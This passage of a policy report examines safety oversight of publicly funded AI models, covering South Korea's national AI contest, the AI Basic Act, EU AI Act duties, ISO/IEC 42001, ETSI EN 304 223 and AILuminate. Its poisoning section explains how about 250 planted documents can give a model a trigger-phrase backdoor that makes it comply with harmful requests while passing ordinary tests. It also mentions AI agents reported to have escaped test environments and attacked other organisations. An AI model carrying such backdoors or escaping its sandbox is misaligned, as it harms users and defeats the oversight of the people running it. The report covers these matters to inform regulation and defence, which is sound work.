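Early testing would also be useful outside the contest. The government is due to open "AI for Everyone", a public chatbot service, in December 2026, with agents that can book train tickets planned for 2027. SBS reports that NIPA's president admitted that little attention had gone to privacy and side effects in the first plans. In late November, the agency was still discussing guardrails and security measures with the three groups of companies involved.

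### One ministry in three roles

The Ministry of Science and ICT funds the models, judges the contest and oversees the institute that could test the results. This is the same conflict of interest as in India, and the ministry has more to lose from a bad result because it has announced that the models put South Korea third in the world.

The agencies below the ministry also have overlapping roles. NIPA supplies chips and helps announce the results. NIA runs the state benchmark and also supplied training data to at least one team, according to ETRI, a government-funded research institute that belonged to NC AI's team. This doesn't show that any test questions leaked into the training data, but an agency that supplies both should publish how it keeps them apart.

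ETRI's part in the contest raises a more specific conflict of interest, because the AI Safety Institute began as part of ETRI. The institute's page on its evaluation work does not mention its parent organisation, and searches did not establish whether it still belongs to ETRI. While NC AI's team was competing, a safety verdict from the institute on any of the five models would have come from an organisation with a stake in one of them. That conflict shrank when the team was eliminated in January 2026, and there is no evidence that the institute took part in the scoring. The ministry still has its own conflict of interest, whether or not the institute belongs to ETRI.

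The contest has some safeguards. The ten experts came from outside the ministry: five from universities, three from industry and two from research bodies. Artificial Analysis, which has no part in the programme, ran a quarter of the second evaluation. The ministry drew the 200 members of the public panel at random from about 1,400 applicants, checked them for conflicts of interest and filtered out block votes, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. When critics suspected that teams had tuned their models to the international tests, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

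These measures protect teams from being treated less fairly than their rivals. They do much less to protect the public from results that make all the models look better than they are, since everyone who helps run the contest benefits when the models look good. Rivalry offers some protection. After the teams presented their first models, public disputes broke out over borrowed code and encoders, and the facts that led to Naver's exit were in its own technical report. Rivals and independent researchers could expose safety faults in the same way, at least in models such as K-EXAONE 2.0 whose parameters are public. But that model has 750 billion parameters and needs several powerful chips to run, which rules out many volunteers.

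Funding may limit the institute as much as its position does. The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 but less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, according to ministry data obtained by a member of parliament and reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). The planned safety spending for the whole year is less than the value of the chips that one team borrows for six months.

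### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a week after the first contest results. It gives the AI Safety Institute a legal basis, which makes it harder for a ministry to close it quietly. It also offers companies voluntary certification of safety and trustworthiness, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

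Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, providers of generative AI must label the content it produces. Companies that use "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's safety or rights, must publish their plans for reducing risks and protecting users. These duties could apply to a hospital service built on a contest model, but the Stimson Center paper *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) finds that the definition of high-impact AI is still unclear.

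Article 32 sets out the main safety duties for developers of the largest models. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also funds the contest. The article does not require an outside test before release.

These duties begin when training uses a total of 10^26 computing operations. Lee mistakenly describes this threshold as a speed, in operations per second. No existing computer comes close to that speed.

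The contest models almost certainly fall below the threshold if they rely on the chips the state provides. Each team had 768 B200s in the first half of 2026 and was due to have about 1,000 in the second. One B200 can perform at most about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training, and six months contain about 1.57 × 10^7 seconds. Without a moment's idle time, 1,000 chips could therefore perform

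1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 1.57 × 10^7 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations,

about a third of the threshold. Eight-bit arithmetic would double the figure and still fall short. In practice, training uses chips at perhaps 40% of their top speed, and at that rate 1,000 of them would need about three and a half years of 16-bit training to reach 10^26. A team could get there sooner by adding many chips of its own.

So the law's strictest safety duties probably don't cover the models that the government is promoting as national achievements. That may be reasonable for the rarest and most extreme dangers, which are more likely to appear first in larger models. But a smaller model can still recommend the wrong dose to a patient or help a fraudster, and the state's backing makes hospitals and public offices more likely to adopt it.

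But the next programme could produce a model that crosses the threshold. Bae told parliament on 23 October that a separate "frontier AI" project would need more than 10,000 chips and produce models with 2 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*. Training on 10,000 B200s at 40% of their top speed would cross the threshold in a little over four months. The government plans to invest public money in the project, which would make it part-owner of a model whose safety reports it receives.

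Enforcement is weak for now. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a thousandth of the value of the chips lent to one team for six months. Lee recommends higher penalties, phased in on a fixed timetable. Lee also reports the criticism that the law requires assessments and documents but focuses little on whether the resulting systems are safe, which applies to the contest as well. In November the government said it would rather amend the Basic Act or other existing laws than pass new ones on AI, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. A duty to submit the largest models for testing before release would therefore most likely come as an amendment to Article 32.

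## The EU AI Act: what the law requires a public model to prove

South Korea's strictest safety duties begin at 10^26 training operations, which its contest models are unlikely to reach. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the strictest duties at a tenth of that, 10^25, and places lighter duties on developers of smaller models. Both sets of duties apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Nearly all the models described so far are of this kind.

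These duties also apply to public bodies. The Act's definition of a provider, quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, includes a public authority that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market, even free of charge. The Act also covers developers outside the EU who offer their models there, so it applies to Switzerland's Apertus. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that are still in research or development and not yet on the market.

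### Duties that apply to every developer

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out developers' basic duties, which are to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The technical documentation must cover the testing process and "the results of its evaluation". This requirement is the closest Article 53 comes to a safety test, but it doesn't specify which harms to test for, how many prompts to use or what failure rate is acceptable. On its face, a developer that had tested only mathematics and coding could comply by recording those scores. The public wouldn't see the results either, because the documentation goes only to regulators who request it.

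Article 53 also exempts open-source models from both documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and must publish the parameters and information about the model's design and use. The exemption is defensible because outsiders can run their own tests on such a model, but nobody has to run them, and the developer doesn't have to record any tests of its own.

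Organisations that adapt someone else's model may have even fewer duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning a model does not automatically make an organisation its provider. A team that adapted a model today the way AI Sweden adapted Llama 3 might therefore have no duties under Article 53, even if its version rarely refused harmful requests.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

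Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the potential to cause large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the main concerns as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers must evaluate these models, and Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that this includes adversarial testing, the Act's name for red teaming.

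| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
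| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Under *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in the last column if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations in total. According to Pinsent Masons, the developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has, but can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains.

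### Working out the threshold for a 70-billion-parameter model

A standard estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

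6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Apertus-70B's estimated training compute is 63% of the threshold. Its developers could have trained it on almost 24 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. The estimate is approximate, but the true total would have to be nearly 60% higher to reach it.

South Korea's contest models could take more than 10^25 operations to train. A team that used its 1,000 borrowed chips at 40% of their top speed to train a single model would pass that threshold in a little over four months. If the team then offered the model in Europe, it would probably have safety duties there that South Korean law doesn't impose.

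The developer of a 70-billion-parameter model like the one in the calculation can comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models without running any safety tests, unless the Commission designates the model. If the model is open source, the developer's main tasks are to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A claim that such a model is "compliant with the AI Act" is therefore no evidence that it is safe. A ministry can learn something from the claim about how the developer handles copyright, but not whether the model gives dangerous medical advice or helps fraudsters. The technical report on Apertus has the word "compliant" in its title, but the evidence of the model's safety comes from tests that Article 53 didn't require.

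Some of the Act's prohibitions apply to models of any size. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026). A publicly funded image or video generator would have to comply, and its developer would be wise to test for such output before release.

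### Whether computing power measures risk

The argument for a computing threshold is mainly practical, because developers have to reserve chips well before a large training run and so know before the model is finished whether it will exceed the threshold. Pinsent Masons finds this reasoning in the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles. A threshold based on test scores would give regulators less warning, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Developers also can't get under a computing threshold by making a model do badly on a test. The threshold is only a first filter, since developers can contest the result and the Commission can add models that the threshold misses.

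Critics reply that a model's abilities depend less and less on the size of its main training run. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names three developments that undermine the threshold. More efficient training produces the same abilities with fewer operations. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model gains abilities first developed in the larger one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can greatly improve its reasoning after the main training run.

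Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens of worked solutions written by a stronger model. This adds about 4.2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the original total. The model might become much better at finding software flaws, or stop refusing many requests it used to refuse, but its total training compute would barely change relative to the threshold.

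Others object that the threshold catches too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher prominent in safety debates, also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification.

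Raising the threshold would answer the second objection but make the first one worse, because even more small but capable models would escape testing. The threshold seems useful for deciding which developers a regulator should contact first, but it's a poor way to decide which models need no safety tests.

Computing power is an especially poor measure of risk for public models, because much of their risk comes from how widely hospitals and public offices use them, as with South Korea's contest models. It also does not show how well a model resists attack, since larger models were not reliably safer in the Seoul study.

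The European Commission explains that a model may pose systemic risk because of its impact on the EU's internal market as well as its abilities. In principle, the Commission could therefore designate a public chatbot used by millions as posing systemic risk. This looks unlikely soon, because an internal note from early 2026 prioritised reviewing the computing threshold and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

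### The Code of Practice as a list of evidence

A public developer that wants to do more than the law requires can follow *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). Independent experts wrote this voluntary code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter helps developers of models with systemic risk to meet Article 55, but developers of smaller models can also follow it.

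The table sets some of the chapter's main expectations beside invented examples of what a public developer could publish for a government chatbot.

| What the chapter expects | What a public developer could publish |
|---|---|
| A safety framework, with criteria for acceptable risk | The harms it covers and the highest tolerated failure rate for each |
| Risk analysis, including model evaluations | Results for the bare model and the guarded system, with the number of independent trials in each language |
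| Evaluation by outside experts | The testers' names, how much access they had, and their own account of the results |
| A reasoned decision that the remaining risk is acceptable | The decision, the reasons for it and the official who made it |
| Security measures | The results of attack tests, and a digital fingerprint that lets users check whether anyone has altered their copy |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | A public log of serious failures and what the developer did about them |

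The developer would have to adapt the chapter, which concentrates on rare, large-scale dangers. A health ministry would need to add ordinary ones, such as wrong drug doses. The chapter's measures against model theft also lose their purpose once the developer has published the parameters, although checks against tampering remain useful.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code and that Meta declined. The Commission's list now has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

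The list appears to include no university or public computing centre, and it doesn't include MBZUAI or the Swiss institutions behind Apertus. Some of the companies may have received public money or computing time for a model, so the list doesn't rule out a publicly funded signatory. A signature would be weak evidence of safety because the Code creates no binding duties of its own, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes, and a company whose models are all below the threshold can sign without having to use the safety chapter.

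### Duties that return when a public body uses the model

A model that Article 55 does not cover can still become part of a system that the Act regulates more strictly. The Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including deciding who receives public benefits, marking exams and prioritising emergency calls. A system that used the model to assess benefit claims would generally be high-risk, but a chatbot that used it to tell people when the benefits office opens would not.

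The high-risk rules are closer to what a citizen would expect from a claim of safety. They set requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, the ability to work properly despite errors or unusual inputs. They apply to the whole system, so they also cover the guardrail and the way staff use the answers. Most of these duties fall on the organisation that builds the system, which may be the ministry itself.

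Some users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using them, and notify the market surveillance authority. The Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and is inviting comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It also allows the Commission to limit specific requirements for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

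A ministry needs to know a model's weaknesses before it can show that a system built on the model is robust, but the exemption for open-source models means their developers don't have to provide this information. A public developer could still provide it by publishing its test results, as the Apertus team did. Otherwise each ministry would have to find the same faults separately.

A simpler chatbot faces few duties. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine. This duty applies to public authorities as well as companies, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A chatbot can meet it and still give a dangerous answer. A service that offers only general information about medicines may not count as high-risk, so a government that promises it is safe would have to choose the tests itself.

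### The missing European standards

The high-risk rules are broad, so developers need more detail to know whether a system is robust enough. The EU plans to provide it through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

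The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the original deadline of April 2025. The Commission then proposed postponing the high-risk rules, with the length of the delay depending on when the standards would be ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The final law uses fixed dates instead, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. In that case a ministry would have to justify its own choice of tests, and two ministries could reach different conclusions about the same model.

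General-purpose models also lack a harmonised standard. Until one is published, Article 53 lets developers rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance. Developers that follow neither the code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it and require the developer to reduce risks. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. For models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts only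 in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Both versions of Apertus came out after the duties began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is probably wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests three days earlier.

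One group of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The Commission also sent these companies guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model. The other group of requests covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen said these went to about 20 recipients, while Mondaq reports more than 30, all of which had failed to publish detailed summaries of their training data.

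The AI Office is more likely to ask a public developer about its training data than about safety, because the safety requests concern duties that don't apply to most public models.

In early November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that requests for information were the usual first step and that formal investigations were possible.

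These incidents also exposed uncertainty about what the law covers. The Act regulates models on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes during testing. The same question would arise if a public laboratory lost control of an unreleased model.

The AI Office is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment. But a report by the Swiss non-profit Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other organisations wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, Uuk reports. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations,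 including claims about test results and computing power.

A developer that understates its training computation could avoid Article 55. Anyone can repeat the calculation for Apertus because its developers published the number of parameters and tokens and the chip time. Other governments could require the same figures from the developers they fund.

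## Standards an auditor could apply: ISO/IEC 42001, ETSI EN 304 223 and test standards

The EU's harmonised standards for AI are late, but a government that wants outsiders to check its claims of safety and security can already use other standards. Different standards cover how an organisation manages AI, how it protects AI from attack, how a model answers test prompts, and how well the tester ran the test.

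An invented case makes the standards easier to compare. A public university uses government money to train an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A health ministry adds a guardrail and releases it as a public chatbot that answers questions about medicines in French and three smaller languages. The ministry promises that the chatbot is safe and secure, and that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its answers give a dangerous dose.

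### ISO/IEC 42001: how the ministry manages AI

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI rather than any software. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, describes it as a template for organisations to adopt.

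The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, each on one aspect of management, as Sajewski (2024), in *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?*, explains. Applied to the health ministry, they would lead an auditor to look for evidence like this:

| Clause | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | A statement of which departments and AI services the management system covers |
| 5. Leadership | An AI policy and a senior official who answers for it |
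| 6. Planning | An assessment of the chatbot's risks and its effects on patients, with a plan to reduce them |
| 7. Support | Trained staff, enough resources and orderly records |
| 8. Operation | Proof that staff carried out the plan and controlled changes to the chatbot |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitoring results, internal audits and management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Records of what went wrong and how staff corrected it |

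An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Mohandas. An anonymous summary, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, lists their subjects, including data, suppliers and the life cycle of AI systems. The ministry doesn't have to use all 38. In a Statement of Applicability, it lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it left out the rest.

According to the same anonymous summary, the audit cycle lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certifying management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. The auditor first reads the ministry's documents to see whether the ministry is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the procedures. If the ministry passes, it receives a certificate, which it can publish, and an audit report, which it usually keeps private.

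Anyone who relies on the certificate should read its scope. The university might be certified for training the model while the ministry has no certificate for running the chatbot. The ministry could then truthfully advertise a "model from a certified developer", even though no auditor had checked the ministry's guardrail or complaint handling.

The ministry could also replace the model or change its guardrail several times between annual visits. ETSI (2026), the European standards body behind EN 304 223, argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. It has published a separate specification, TS 104 008, for automated and continuous assessment.

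### ISO/IEC 42006: rules for the auditors

For about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, certification bodies had no international standard for what an AI auditor should know. ISO/IEC 42006 filled that gap in July 2025. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 so that certification bodies have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives the newness of the market as the reason for specific competence criteria. An auditor experienced in checking factories' quality procedures might not notice that a ministry had tested its chatbot only in French.

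*New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), an announcement by the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the subjects that ISO/IEC 42006 addresses. A ministry that shows a certificate from 2024 should be able to say whether its certification body has since adopted ISO/IEC 42006, because the certificate could otherwise remain valid until 2027 based on an audit that predates the standard.

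### Why a certificate doesn't reveal the failure rate

Better auditors would still check the organisation, because IEC (2025) defines their work as third-party certification of AI management systems at organisations that provide, develop or use AI.

Suppose two ministries run similar chatbots. The first decides to tolerate a dangerous dose in 1 in 20 answers. Its staff test the chatbot, find a rate of 4%, record the result and approve the launch. The second tolerates 1 in 1,000, finds a rate of 0.05% and also approves the launch. Both assessed the risk, followed their own rules and kept records, so both could receive the same certificate, although the first chatbot gives dangerous doses 80 times as often. A third ministry with a safer chatbot than either would fail the audit if it had kept no records.

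A good auditor would probably question a decision to tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 20 for medicines, and the impact assessment should make that decision hard to defend. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum failure rate for a health chatbot, and the auditor doesn't test the chatbot with thousands of questions.

The certificate is still useful as evidence that somebody is responsible for the chatbot and that staff record and correct its mistakes. The ministry could make it more useful by adopting the promised rate of 1 in 1,000 as a formal objective. The auditor would then have to check that staff had measured the rate and acted on the result, but would rely on the ministry's test results rather than produce new ones.

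ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard, as the title of iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) shows. That alone doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

### ETSI EN 304 223: security from design to retirement

EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers security, which ISO/IEC 42001 treats as one management subject among many. It became a European standard in December 2025. It builds on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. It is free to download, whereas ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006 alone.

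The standard has 13 principles in five stages and divides the work by role. The university is the developer and the ministry is the system operator. A national archive that supplied text and controls how others may use it would be a data custodian. The standard isn't meant for academics whose systems will never leave the laboratory, but that exception doesn't apply to this university because its model is going into public service.

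In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an auditor can find that a system conforms even if its developer ignored every recommendation.

**Design (principles 1 to 4).** The university and the ministry have to train their staff in AI security, analyse threats and give the chatbot only the permissions it needs. A chatbot that looks up pharmacies' opening hours should not be able to open patients' records. Both organisations must also design the system to withstand attacks, but the standard doesn't specify how many may succeed. A developer that leaves jailbreak resistance to others, as the Apertus team did, has to tell the operator about threats it can't resolve, and the operator has to tell the users.

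**Development (principles 5 to 9).** This stage contains most of the requirements that matter for a public model:

- *Origin of data.* The university must document where it got its public training data, how it obtained them and how it used them. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of each web page, and the date and time of collection.
- *Supply chain.* The ministry must justify in writing any poorly documented or poorly secured component it uses. Anyone who plans to use or adapt a released model must rerun evaluations on it.
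- *Access.* The university must control who can reach the model, the data and the training machines, and keep development separate from other work. It must also publish a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the model's components, so that the ministry can check that nobody has altered its copy.
- *Testing.* The university must test the model as part of a security assessment before releasing it, and the ministry must test the chatbot before launch. ETSI sets no pass mark, and it only recommends independent security testers.

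**Deployment (principle 10).** The ministry must explain to users how it will use and store their data, and give them guidance on the chatbot's limits and likely failures.

**Maintenance (principles 11 and 12).** The university must supply security updates where possible. The ministry must log what the system and its users do, but analysing those logs for signs of an attack is only a recommendation, so an operator could conform without reading them. Repeating the security tests after a major update is also only a recommendation.

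**End of life (principle 13).** When the ministry retires the chatbot, it must securely delete the relevant data and settings. The university can't recall copies of the model that others have downloaded, even if it deletes its own. ETSI acknowledges that some of its requirements for developers apply less to open-source models.

An auditor who applied EN 304 223 would produce a report listing the evidence for each requirement. A companion ETSI document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformance. The report would support a claim that a model is "secure" much better than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because it would cover access rights, tampering and the servers. But an auditor could confirm that every requirement is met without learning what share of jailbreaks succeeds. The standard also isn't designed to catch a model telling a patient who asks in good faith the wrong dose.

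### Poisoned training data

The requirement to record where data came from is mainly a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. The planted documents can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, and that larger datasets therefore gave more protection. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the university's 15 trillion tokens would have to plant about 9 million documents, assuming an average of 1,680 tokens each.

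Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to create a backdoor that would make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

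In fine-tuning, the team again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Without the trigger, the Llama model still behaved normally.

This is a serious problem for anyone who tests only the finished model. The ministry's chatbot could pass thousands of test questions and still fail every time a prompt contains the trigger phrase, because testers who don't know the phrase would almost certainly never type it.

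Reading the training data wouldn't help much either. At 1,680 tokens per document, 15 trillion tokens make about 9 billion documents. A team that inspected a million of them at random would have about a 3% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned documents. Automated filters might do better if the developer knew what to look for.

Records of origin are useful because people usually discover poisoning after training, if at all. If someone reports that an attacker controlled a website during a particular week, the university can check whether it collected pages from that site then. Apertus allows more scrutiny, because outsiders can search its published training data. A fingerprint of the model file cannot reveal this kind of poisoning, because a model poisoned during training will still match its own fingerprint.

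ETSI's rules are weaker for text that the developer commissions privately. The university must document the origin of public data, but ETSI only recommends recording the source of examples written by contractors, such as model answers for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate such contractors, although they add that there is less research on how feasible this is.

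The experiment undermines the assumption that a huge dataset is protected by its size, but it doesn't show that someone could sabotage a real public model with 250 web pages. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, so the university's model would have more than five times the parameters and almost 60 times the text. The backdoors were also simple, and a more complex behaviour might need more documents. Most importantly, the team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the main training survives realistic safety training later. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

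### AILuminate: grading the model's answers

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 304 223, the AILuminate benchmark supplies a set of test questions. MLCommons, an industry and academic association known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that builds AI testing tools. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe its first full version in *AILuminate*.

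It covers 12 categories of hazard in three groups:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Dependent on context | Sexual content; specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections |

Each language is meant to have 24,000 prompts. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test, with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train its model on the answers. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can swap in to look for signs of such training. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so the secret prompts never have to pass through the developer's servers.

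Some prompts imitate a user who asks for something harmful directly, and others imitate one who uses a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Several AI models then judge whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small sample. MLCommons doesn't disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise install the same combination as a guardrail and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

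The benchmark assigns one of five grades based on the share of violating answers. Four of the grades depend on a reference system. To construct it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores.

| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference system's share |
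| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

A model's relative grade can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers and the university's model in 2.5%. The ratio is 1.25, which earns a Good. If better small models later bring the reference rate down to 1%, the ratio rises to 2.5 and the same model gets a Fair. A relative grade suits a buyer comparing models, but a ministry that has promised a particular failure rate needs the underlying percentage.

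The Excellent grade is absolute, so it can be compared with such a promise. It allows at most 12 violations on 12,000 prompts. If the prompts were independent and the jury made no errors, 12 violations would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.16%, at 95% confidence. For a single hazard, with 1,000 prompts, one violation would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.47%. Some prompts are variants of others, which makes the evidence weaker than these figures suggest. Ghosh and colleagues consider the jury's errors the largest source of uncertainty and report that it flags safe answers as unsafe much more often than it passes unsafe ones. A model's range of likely scores can span more than one grade.

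### What an AILuminate grade would mean for the health chatbot

The grade for specialised advice doesn't measure whether medical advice is correct. Under the rules, graders check only whether an answer gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer. An answer that recommends ten times the safe dose passes if it adds "please consult a pharmacist", while an answer with the right dose and no disclaimer fails. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not cover. Even a perfect grade would therefore be no evidence for the ministry's promise about doses.

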